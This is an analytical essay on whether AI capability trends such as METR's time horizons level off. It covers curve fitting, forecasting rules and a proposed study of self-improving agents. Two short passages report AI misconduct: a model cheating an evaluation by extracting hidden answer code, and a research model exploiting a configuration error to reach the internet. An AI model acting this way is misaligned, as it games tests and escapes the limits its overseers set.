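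A speed-up on a test program also depends on how much waste the program contained, as Recursive's two results show, and it may not carry over to the research that produces new models. METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's work on its models had doubled, which is far below a 17-fold speed-up.

Speed-ups level off when measured as time saved, just as the savings on a one-dollar task can't exceed one dollar. A 3-fold speed-up removes 67% of a program's running time and a 52-fold speed-up removes 98%, so further speed-ups can remove at most another 2% of the original time.

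## Why early data seldom show where a curve levels off

Until growth slows noticeably, a curve with a ceiling looks almost the same as one without. Most experiments on self-revising systems ran for too few rounds to reveal a ceiling. A longer record helps only if it includes the slowdown. This applies even to METR's series of time horizons, the best-known long record of AI progress, which starts with models from 2019.

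### Three curves with the same start

Suppose three quantities start at 1 with the same growth rate, g. The first grows exponentially. The other two follow the logistic equation, in which growth slows as the level A approaches the ceiling K, which is 1,000 for one and 100 for the other. Each row of the table shows all three at the same moment.

| Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
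|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.98 |
| 5 | 4.98 | 4.81 |
| 10 | 9.91 | 9.17 |
| 20 | 19.6 | 16.8 |
| 50 | 47.7 | 33.6 |
| 100 | 91.0 | 50.3 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 91.0 |

When the exponential curve reaches 10, the two curves that level off have reached about 9.9 and 9.2, so measurement errors of 10% would hide the difference. Yet one of their ceilings is ten times the other, and the exponential has no ceiling.

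The curves stay close because a logistic curve grows at the rate g(1 − A/K). With a ceiling of 1,000, this rate falls only from 99.9% of g to 99% of g while the level rises tenfold. Armstrong's *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* describes the forecaster's task as telling apart two exponentials with almost the same growth rate, at the very start of their ranges. (A sigmoid is any S-shaped curve, and the logistic curve is the most familiar one.)

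The task is harder because the forecaster doesn't know g either. Armstrong's earlier post *Distinguishing logistic curves* compares a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, up to its inflection point, with the exponential 0.51e^(0.69x). The gap between them never exceeds 2% of the ceiling. The exponential can fit this closely because its growth rate of 0.69 is lower than the logistic curve's starting rate of 1, which compensates for the logistic curve's slowdown. On a logarithmic scale, the mismatch is easier to see at the low end, where the exponential can be almost twice as high, but early measurements are often the least reliable.

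Armstrong notes that a logistic curve has three free parameters, so three perfect readings determine it completely. Suppose a forecaster measures a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 at the points where the exponential it initially follows reaches 1, 3.16 and 10. Exact readings would be 1, 3.10 and 9.17, and fitting a logistic curve to them recovers the ceiling of 100. If the third reading is 4% too high, the estimated ceiling is about 1,050. If it is 5% too high, the fitted curve grows faster than exponentially and has no ceiling. If it is 5% too low, the estimated ceiling is 45.

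Measurement errors matter much less in later readings. If the forecaster takes the second and third readings when the exponential has reached 31.6 and 1,000, the curve is at 24.2 and 91.0. A 5% error in the last reading then moves the fitted ceiling only to 94 or 106.

### Dampening that leaves no trace

Averaging many readings can reduce noise if their errors are independent. Armstrong's deeper point is that the forecaster doesn't know the curve is logistic.

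In the logistic equation, the dampening term grows in proportion to A/K, the current level divided by the ceiling. This proportionality follows from particular assumptions. For an epidemic, it assumes that everyone has the same number of friends, chosen at random from the whole population, and meets them equally often. Under these assumptions, when half the population has had the disease, half of an infected person's meetings can't spread it, so the growth rate is half its original value. Real people have different numbers of friends, share friends with one another, and change their behaviour during an epidemic. Armstrong therefore replaces A/K with an unknown function that is small at low levels and approaches 1 at the ceiling. He plotted the curves for several such functions, and they all started at the same level and speed but ended up far apart.

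A curve can match an exponential closely and still be near its ceiling, as the equation dA/dt = gA(1 − (A/K)^θ) shows. With a ceiling K of 100 and θ of 10, the curve is less than one part in a billion below the exponential when the exponential is at 10, and it is at 49.995 when the exponential is at 50. After the exponential doubles twice more, the curve is at 99.99 and has practically stopped growing. Until shortly before it levels off, it follows the exponential much more closely than the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 does, even though its own ceiling is a tenth as high.

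In the extreme case, the dampening is exactly zero until some level, so even more precise early data would contain no trace of it. Armstrong's example is the spread of a new technology, which starts with enthusiasts and reaches reluctant buyers last. If the two groups behave differently, sales to the enthusiasts carry no information about the turning point. A shortage of electricity or training data could affect AI progress in the same way, slowing it only once demand exceeds supply.

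Armstrong adds that a forecaster can sometimes infer the ceiling without knowing exactly how growth will slow. An epidemic, for example, can't infect more people than there are. If each infected person would infect three others in a fully susceptible, evenly mixed population, new infections start to decline once two-thirds of the people are immune. When the ceiling is known, he suggests drawing a pure exponential up to it and estimating how far the real curve will lag. Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, but METR's time horizons have no known maximum.

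*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) examines how well S-curves fitted to past data predict later data. The curves often match the past data impressively well, but their forecasts tend to be poor unless the fitted data run from before the inflection point to after it.

### An S-curve through METR's time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues, who introduced the time horizon, fitted an S-curve in 2025 and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani repeated the fit with newer data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) and put the inflection point in the past, on 6 June 2025.

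One analysis fitted a curve to the 15 models that had set records on METR's measure, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve is a logistic function of release date, with parameters for its ceiling, its steepness and the date of its inflection point. The analysis used the parameter values that minimized the mean squared difference between the curve and the models' readings, with both measured in minutes.

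They also compared several other curves. The last column of the table is the square root of their figure, which is the typical error in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| One S-curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two multiplied S-curves | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Two multiplied flexible curves (splines) | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
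| Two components with exponential growth | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve has by far the smallest error, but because errors are measured in minutes, the latest models determine its shape almost alone. A 10% miss adds about 188 to the sum of squares for GPT-5, whose horizon on METR's original tasks was 137 minutes, but only 0.16 for GPT-4, whose horizon Nguyen and Fithian put at 4 minutes. The latest models' horizons had been rising by similar numbers of minutes, as an S-curve does around its inflection point.

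METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts equally for every AI model. The table measures error differently, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair to METR's curve. They also point out that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it, and that their own curves have more parameters than METR's exponential, which makes a close fit easier.

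### Two S-curves multiplied together

Ge and colleagues also give a reason why growth might look exponential and then stop. They treat a model's horizon as a product of two technologies, the basic language model and the later training in step-by-step reasoning:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and base and reasoning are each S-curves in the release date. The reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The fit puts the base curve's inflection point on 21 November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model came out, and the reasoning curve's on 6 June 2026. On this account, reasoning became the main source of gains just as those from larger models and more data were fading.

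A more general version of the proof covers any number of multiplied S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. If five curves start out growing at the same fractional rate, their product grows at five times that rate. Each time a curve levels off, the product's growth rate falls by one-fifth of its starting value, until it reaches zero. With many curves, the product can look like a long exponential whose growth rate gradually falls.

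In Ge and colleagues' model, the product must level off because it has a finite number of components and each has a ceiling. The data determine only when that happens. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is built in. They say the real question is whether there will be another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and they leave it to people who know the field.

The date also depends heavily on the curve chosen. The single S-curve stops accelerating in June 2025, but the two-part model gives almost the same forecasts as METR's exponential until July 2026 and flattens only afterwards. The same paper fits both curves to METR's results for the same models.

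Ge and colleagues write that data alone can't rule out either continued exponential growth, which they call plausible, or a plateau. A later version, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, has the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The goal stated in its abstract is still to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast.

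### The models that came next

A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the readings around June 2025 give a rough value for the ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released that July. Doubling these values puts the ceiling between about 3 hours and 3 hours 40 minutes.

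METR (2026) later reported a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, more than three times the fitted ceiling. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, more than four times the ceiling.

These values aren't directly comparable with the older ones. Ge and colleagues used results from METR's original tasks, but METR changed its task suite in January 2026. METR (2026) reports that the new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and that the estimates for the 14 models it remeasured changed "somewhat". The change of suite alone could explain Opus 4.6's result only if it had more than tripled the older models' horizons.

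The estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. Other reasonable ways to fit the success curve lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 35%. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, better than it really did, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. METR's formula can fit failures on very easy tasks only by flattening the whole success curve. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

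Even 7 hours 11 minutes is about twice the fitted ceiling, but the bottom of the interval, 5.3 hours, is only about one and a half times the ceiling, and a moderate effect from the new suite could explain almost all of that difference. The Opus 4.6 result alone therefore leaves a small chance that the S-curve is right. The Mythos Preview result makes that chance much smaller, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and METR (2026) describes even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

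The series has since become harder to interpret. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how METR treated attempts to cheat (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. They also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful.

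The S-curve was wrong about when growth would stop, but a ceiling may still exist, since another S-curve with a ceiling of 100 or 1,000 hours would have fit the new readings. The exponential trend also predicted too little growth. In January 2026, Cotra extrapolated it with some allowance for faster recent progress and got a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March, she considered that much too low. The best model had gone from about 5 hours to about 12 in two and a half months, while doubling every seven months would have taken it only to about 6.4.

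Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that gains on tasks a program can check exaggerate progress on actual work. He reports that the length of real research tasks that models at OpenAI could do with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. If he is right, the curve for messy work is lower and flatter than the curve for checkable tasks. It could still have no ceiling, and a few months of data can't settle that for either curve.

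### Testing curves on data they have not seen

Fitting each curve to the early part of a series and comparing its forecasts with the later part is a better test than how closely the curve fits past data. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 for the four measures in its study of whether progress had accelerated: its Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML.

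Epoch AI fitted each candidate curve to the first four or five data points, or a few more, and compared its predictions with the later points. It then added one point to the fitting data and repeated the process. Its main measure was the average error over the following six months. It also checked how easily the ranking of curves changed when it left out a single point or a tenth of the data, and counted a curve among the best if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those checks.

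On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. But on individual measures, several other accelerating curves did about as well. The candidates included a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and a single straight line, which means steady exponential growth when fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon. The data could rule out some of these curves but couldn't determine the growth rate precisely.

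Epoch AI designed its comparison to detect acceleration, not to find a ceiling. None of its eight candidate curves was an S-curve, and none could level off. The lines with a change of slope could have shown progress slowing, but only to a lower constant pace.

Ge and colleagues' curve has been through one round of the missing test. They fitted an S-curve to models up to November 2025, and over the next six months METR's estimates rose to several times the curve's ceiling. An S-curve with a higher ceiling would have done better, but its six-month forecasts would have been nearly the same as an exponential's. In the three-curve example, the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 rises to 19.6 while the exponential doubles from 10 to 20. Accurate six-month forecasts therefore can't establish whether a distant ceiling exists.

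### How long a poorly understood trend should last

Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten uses the failed forecast as his main example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He grants that every exponential eventually flattens, but objects to the habit of expecting it to flatten right now. His other examples are solar power forecasts, which for years predicted that new installations would level off even as they kept growing, and United Nations projections that falling birth rates would stabilise sooner than they did.

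He thinks the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. For someone who doesn't understand it at all, he recommends Lindy's law, which says that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. A geyser is unlikely to erupt in the next hour if it last erupted 100,000 years ago, but it may well do so if it erupted ten minutes ago. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old, so by this rule he gives a 22% chance that the trend will end within two years.

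The figure follows from one assumption, that the observer comes across the trend at a random moment of its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. If the trend ends within two years, it will have lasted less than nine years in total, so more than 7/9 of its life is already over. The chance of that is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. In general, a trend of age a lasts at least s more years with probability

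a / (a + s)

Under this Pareto distribution, the chance that the trend lasts at least s more years is 7/(7 + s), so it has even odds of lasting another seven. The average remaining life is infinite, because it equals the area under 7/(7 + s), which grows without limit as the harmonic series does. Alexander writes that a process lasts about as long again "on average", but his calculation supports this only for the median.

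Squaring the formula gives a different Pareto distribution, in which the average remaining life is exactly seven years. The chance that the trend ends within two years is then 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%. The table shows how much the answer depends on the distribution and on when the trend began.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of an end within two years | Same, with the squared formula |
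|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, Alexander's date for GPT-1 | 9 years | 18% | 33% |
| 2019, his start of the current era | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| 2024, the first reasoning models | 2 years | 50% | 75% |

There is a good case for the last row. Alexander's rule concerns the time since a trend last changed shape, and Epoch AI found such a change in 2024, when progress sped up. But a start in 2019 or earlier is also reasonable if a forecaster treats each new method as part of one long trend, and the rule gives no way to choose between the two starting dates.

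The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also questionable, because people write about its future when it has become striking or when they suspect it is about to break.

A trend can also end without reaching a ceiling. The trend in time horizons could end because progress speeds up, as in 2024, or because it settles into a slower pace that never stops. Alexander's 22% chance that the trend ends within two years is therefore an upper limit on the chance that a ceiling ends it in that time. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about elevenfold in two years, so such a ceiling would be less than eleven times the present level. A thousandfold rise would take about six years, and the same formula puts the chance of a ceiling below that level at 45% or less.

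Alexander uses the rule to argue that anyone who claims AI progress will stop short of some dangerous level should either present a model of what will stop it or explain why the rule doesn't apply. He illustrates such a model with the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines, each approaching its own limit. An engineer could have worked out that the last, the ramjet, would reach its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and an economist could have predicted that no government would pay for a successor.

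## Evidence that separates a ceiling from a pause

A forecaster can seldom tell from the shape of a curve whether a slowdown is permanent. A chain of improvements may be near a ceiling, or it may temporarily lack something it needs. Its gains may also be shrinking too slowly for the total to stay bounded, in which case progress keeps slowing but never stops. Examining the inputs, the tasks and the limits of the problem can sometimes show which case applies.

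### Gain per unit of input

A programme that loses half its computing power will probably slow down, however far it is from any limit. Dividing the gain by the computing power used corrects for this. If a programme gains 10 points one quarter with 100 units of computing power and 5 points the next with 50 units, the gain per unit is the same, and the smaller supply explains the slowdown. If the gain halves while the supply stays at 100 units, something other than the supply of computing power caused the slowdown.

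The correction can mislead if the unit is wrong. If each doubling of the total computing power used so far adds 10 points, a programme that has used 100 units gains 10 points from the next 100, then 5.8, 4.2 and 3.2 from each 100 after that, yet the level has no ceiling. Plotting the level against the logarithm of the total input is safer. A straight rising line means that more computing power would keep raising the level. A line that flattens suggests a ceiling but doesn't prove one, since the level could still be rising without limit, only more slowly than the logarithm.

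The total also has to include AI agents, which are now an input that matters. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of agents in October 2026 at $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. If output rises steadily while an input grows that fast, the gain per unit of that input is falling, but a plot of output against time doesn't show this. Adding agents to chips and staff requires a rate of exchange between them. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These are opinions, but few other figures put the three inputs on one scale.

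The training pauses of 2026 are slowdowns with a documented outside cause. In August, OpenAI announced that it had halted part of its reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful answers) for two weeks. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models and, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), used the time to strengthen its defences. Training resumed on 1 October, after a pause that The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* puts at 11 days.

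Security decisions started and ended these pauses, so nobody would mistake them for a ceiling. They would not appear on a plot against computing power, because a halted training run uses none, and they would hardly show on a plot against the date. METR's original chart had the time horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America. At that rate, 11 days without progress would leave the horizon about 6% shorter than it would otherwise have been, and METR's margin of error for a single model can be many times larger. The pauses illustrate why the correction is needed, but they were too short to test it.

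Companies can also appear to slow down because they hold back their best models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that the public models alone are consistent with an unchanged pace at Anthropic, apart from a jump at Claude Mythos. Including recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7-fold to about 1.9-fold. He also reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is direct evidence against a nearby ceiling, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

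The correction is good at detecting a shortage but is much weaker evidence for a ceiling, because returns to each input also fall in chains that never level off.

### Response to a new kind of input

A new method or input can take progress past the limit of an old method, but not past a limit of the problem itself.

In November 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had plateaued. The first reasoning models were just appearing, and Epoch AI found that they brought a one-off jump in performance as well as a steeper trend. Sutskever may have been right about pre-training, but anyone who had inferred a ceiling on AI progress as a whole was wrong. The data don't show which new input made the difference because, as Epoch AI points out, companies began to use more reinforcement learning,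 to spend more computing power while a model answers, and to have models write out their reasoning, all within a few months.

A renewal of this kind may also fade. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* considers whether one fast-growing input caused the speed-up of 2024 and 2025. If that input was reinforcement learning, progress would slow once companies could no longer scale it up so quickly, probably within little more than a year of the post. Progress would slow in a similar way if the input was the computing power used while the model answers, as Ord proposes. The horizon's doubling time would then return from about 3.5 months to the earlier seven. After two years of the faster pace, horizons would still be about ten times longer than under the old trend, and they would keep growing. A forecaster who saw only the slowdown could easily mistake it for the start of a plateau.

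Claims about the limits of scaling have returned. In November 2026, *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Stanford study's conclusion that scaling is hitting limits. Scaling is one way of making progress, so the experience of 2024 is a reason to ask what could replace it.

In 1939, a Messerschmitt with a piston engine and propeller set an airspeed record of 755 km/h. Thirty years later, the record for piston aircraft was 777 km/h, 3% higher, while jets had taken the overall record past 3,300 km/h. A forecast in 1939 that propeller aircraft were near their limit would have been right, but applying that limit to all aircraft would have underestimated the later record by a factor of more than four.

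The overall record then stopped rising as well, at about 3,500 km/h in 1976. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes this to a lack of will to build a successor. Higher speeds were physically possible, since the rocket-powered X-15, launched from a larger aircraft, had reached about 7,270 km/h in 1967. The record has stayed flat for half a century, and a forecaster who looked only at the curve would have good reason to call it a ceiling.

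Renewed progress after a stall rules out any ceiling below the level it reaches. A continued stall is weaker evidence for a ceiling, because perhaps nobody made a serious attempt to improve, so the number of failed attempts matters. Suppose that, if there were room to improve, each serious attempt at a new method would have a 20% chance of success. Ten failures in a row would then happen about 11% of the time, whereas at a true ceiling they are certain, so they would raise the odds of a ceiling about ninefold. However, published records seldom include the number of failed attempts a forecaster would need for this calculation, and the 20% is itself a guess.

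### Known headroom

In a few cases, a forecaster can measure the distance to the limit. Merge sort is so close to the proved minimum number of comparisons that a halt in progress there would be permanent. The record for matrix multiplication is still well above its proved bound, so the near-standstill since 1990 could be a pause of any length. Physics also sets a minimum for energy use, and a task already near that minimum cannot improve much further. Present chips are still far from Landauer's limit, so that limit can't be slowing them now.

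A proved bound is the best evidence for a ceiling, but nobody has proved a useful one for general intelligence. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several possible limits but does not estimate how far away they are. Even an optimal reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game that starts from a bad enough position, and could not predict some chaotic systems. A civilisation confined to one solar system has the energy of one star, and spreading further would be slow. An explosion might also stall much earlier because of some limitation in the AI system that started it.

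The paper adds that forecasters often assume an intelligence explosion would stop only at the limits of intelligence. If it can stop earlier, different explosions may end at different levels. This suggests a test that doesn't require a proved bound. If two chains of self-improvement start from different systems and end at different levels, the lower one reached a ceiling of its own, below what the problem allows. If they end at the same level, a common limit becomes more likely, though they may have stopped there because they share a method.

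### Slowing on open-ended measures

Gains on a test have to slow as scores near 100%, so a slowdown is stronger evidence of a ceiling if it also appears on tasks that are still hard. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. The gains in percentage points are almost equal, but the odds of success rose 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones. If agents were nearing a ceiling on long tasks, the odds would probably have risen less on those tasks than on the shorter ones. However, OpenAI's staff may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents, which could have affected these figures.

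The average success rate across different kinds of work can rise more slowly without any ceiling on ability. In OpenAI's breakdown, agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involve launching one, and 25% of those that involve writing code to run finished models. If the odds of success doubled for every kind of task, the success rate would rise by 9 percentage points for monitoring and 15 for writing code. As more kinds of task approach 100% success, the average rises more slowly, even if the odds keep doubling at the same pace.

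The highest achievable score may also be below 100%. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues first tested their scoring program on patches known to be correct, and it rejected 23 of 50. An agent that solved every task would have levelled off at 54%, which would have looked like a ceiling on its ability. They traced the failures to five faults in the program, fixed the two that affected several tasks, and rebuilt the set of tasks before running the experiment. Epoch AI handles a similar problem in WeirdML by rescaling each score between what guessing would achieve and the highest score the question allows.

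Open-ended tasks keep models from reaching full marks, but they make progress harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This shows weak performance, but only results from successive models on the same tasks could show a slowdown. If progress on such work proves slower, a ceiling is only one possible explanation. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, so models may lack a training signal that someone could supply.

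### The rate at which gains shrink

A forecaster can also measure how fast the gains decline and apply the convergence tests. This works well when the decline is steep. For example, even rough measurements can distinguish a chain whose gains halve at each step from one whose gains fall as 1/n. By the sixth step, the gain is 3% of the first in the halving chain and 17% in the other. By the tenth, the figures are 0.2% and 10%.

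The test is almost useless near the border between bounded and unbounded totals. For example, gains that fall as n^−0.9 have an unbounded total, while gains that fall as n^−1.1 have a bounded one. After 20 steps, the totals are 4.1 and 3.2 times the first gain, and the twentieth gains differ by a factor of about 1.8. If individual gains typically scatter around the trend by a factor of two, the fitted exponent has a standard error of about 0.2, as large as the difference between the two exponents. Reducing that error to 0.05 takes about 200 steps, and few chains of improvement have run that long.

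Knowing the exponent exactly would still leave the question open, because the calculation assumes that the gains follow a power law forever. Suppose the gains of n^−0.9 are multiplied by e^(−n/200), a factor that starts near 1 and shrinks towards zero. No gain changes by more than 10% over the first 20 steps, but the chain now has a ceiling, at about 6.7 times the first gain above its start. Conversely, adding 0.2% of the first gain to every gain in the n^−1.1 chain changes the first 20 gains by at most about 5%, but makes the total unbounded.

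### What local measurements can and can't support

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a general reason for this difficulty. Suppose researchers measure the speed of progress f(A) at every level from 1 to 1,000 and find that it always equals A, which is exponential growth. Here are three ways the curve could continue above 1,000:

- The speed stays equal to A, and growth remains exponential.
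- The speed becomes A²/1,000, and capability reaches infinity one unit of time after passing 1,000.
- The speed becomes A(2 − A/1,000), and capability approaches a ceiling of 2,000.

All three join the measured curve at 1,000 without a jump, and no measurement below that level favours one over the others. Whether capability reaches infinity at a finite date depends on whether the area under 1/f from the present level to infinity is finite. The paper calls this a global property, because faster growth in one range can make up for slow growth in another.

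Whether there is a ceiling also depends on f across all levels, but here fast growth at some levels can't make up for f reaching zero at another. If f falls to zero at 2,000, the chain stops there, however fast it climbed before and however large f would be at 3,000. According to the paper, small changes to f usually don't affect the long-run behaviour, except when they push the speed to zero or below somewhere along the path. To rule out a ceiling, a forecaster would need to know that f stays above zero at every higher level.

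Accelerating growth also doesn't show that the level will become infinite in finite time. If monthly growth goes from 10% to 20% to 30% and keeps rising by the same amount each month, the level grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. That is faster than any exponential, but finite at every date.

Local measurements still support narrower conclusions. A growth exponent above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is some evidence against it. The paper also gives weight to how far and how quickly companies can shorten the generation time, and it suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Measurements can't refute the claim that a ceiling exists at some level, but they can refute a ceiling at a stated level. For example, a system that reaches 201 disproves a ceiling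 of 200.

### A study that could decide more

The most informative study would slow a chain of self-improvements, or wait for it to slow on its own, and then change one possible cause at a time. The study would have to be small enough to repeat, for example one that follows a coding agent as it rewrites itself over a hundred rounds on a fixed budget.

The researchers would hold the tasks, the scoring program, the computing power per step and the human help constant. Burtsev's cost measure of capability suits such a study because it has no maximum score. It also holds resource prices fixed, so a fall in the price of chips would not count as better AI. The researchers should first check that the scoring program accepts known correct answers, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' experience shows.

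At each step, the researchers would record:

- the cost measure, and the success rate on tasks of several difficulties, including some that the first system cannot do
- every input, with failed attempts counted as well as successful ones
- how long the step took
- the share of tasks that the system solves in at least one of many attempts, which separates new abilities from quicker use of old ones
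- whether the system revised its predecessor's work or started again, which Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues did not check in their own experiment

A study of large models would also need a separate measure of pre-training. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word of a text, and has published it for its base models over time. If only perplexity plateaued, that would point to pre-training as the part that had stalled. Perplexity has a floor above its theoretical minimum because no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows exactly where that floor is.

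In a second chain, run alongside the first on the same budget, the original system would make every change, as in the control run of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The difference between the chains measures the feedback. Estimating the reproduction number also requires records of how much each improvement speeds up later research and how much harder research has become.

Once the gains had stayed below a tenth of the first gain for several steps, the researchers would copy the stalled chain and change one thing in each copy. The outcomes would differ with the cause:

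| Change to the stalled chain | The problem sets a ceiling | The method sets a ceiling | An input is short |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of the scarce input | no lasting gain | no lasting gain | large gains return |
| A new method | no lasting gain | large gains return | little change, unless the method needs less of the input |
| A different starting system | same final level | same final level if it uses the same method | stalls again, at a level that depends on the supply |

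The unchanged chain would also keep running, to detect slow growth without a ceiling. If its gains fall as 1/n, steps 101 to 200 add about as much as steps 51 to 100 did. If they shrink by a fixed fraction at each step, steps 101 to 200 add almost nothing.

The researchers would have to fix the criteria before the run. Those who expect a ceiling might predict a final level and be judged right if every copy ends within 2% of it. Those who expect a temporary slowdown might be judged right if some copy's gain per step returns to half its initial size and stays there for ten steps. Running each copy several times would guard against luck, since the more copies there are, the more likely it is that one improves by chance. A result between the two would favour slow growth, or a ceiling higher than predicted.

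If even one copy started improving again and kept improving, that would be enough to show that the slowdown was temporary. If none did, the result would show a ceiling only for the inputs, methods and starting systems that the researchers had tried, unless a proof also established a limit for the problem itself.
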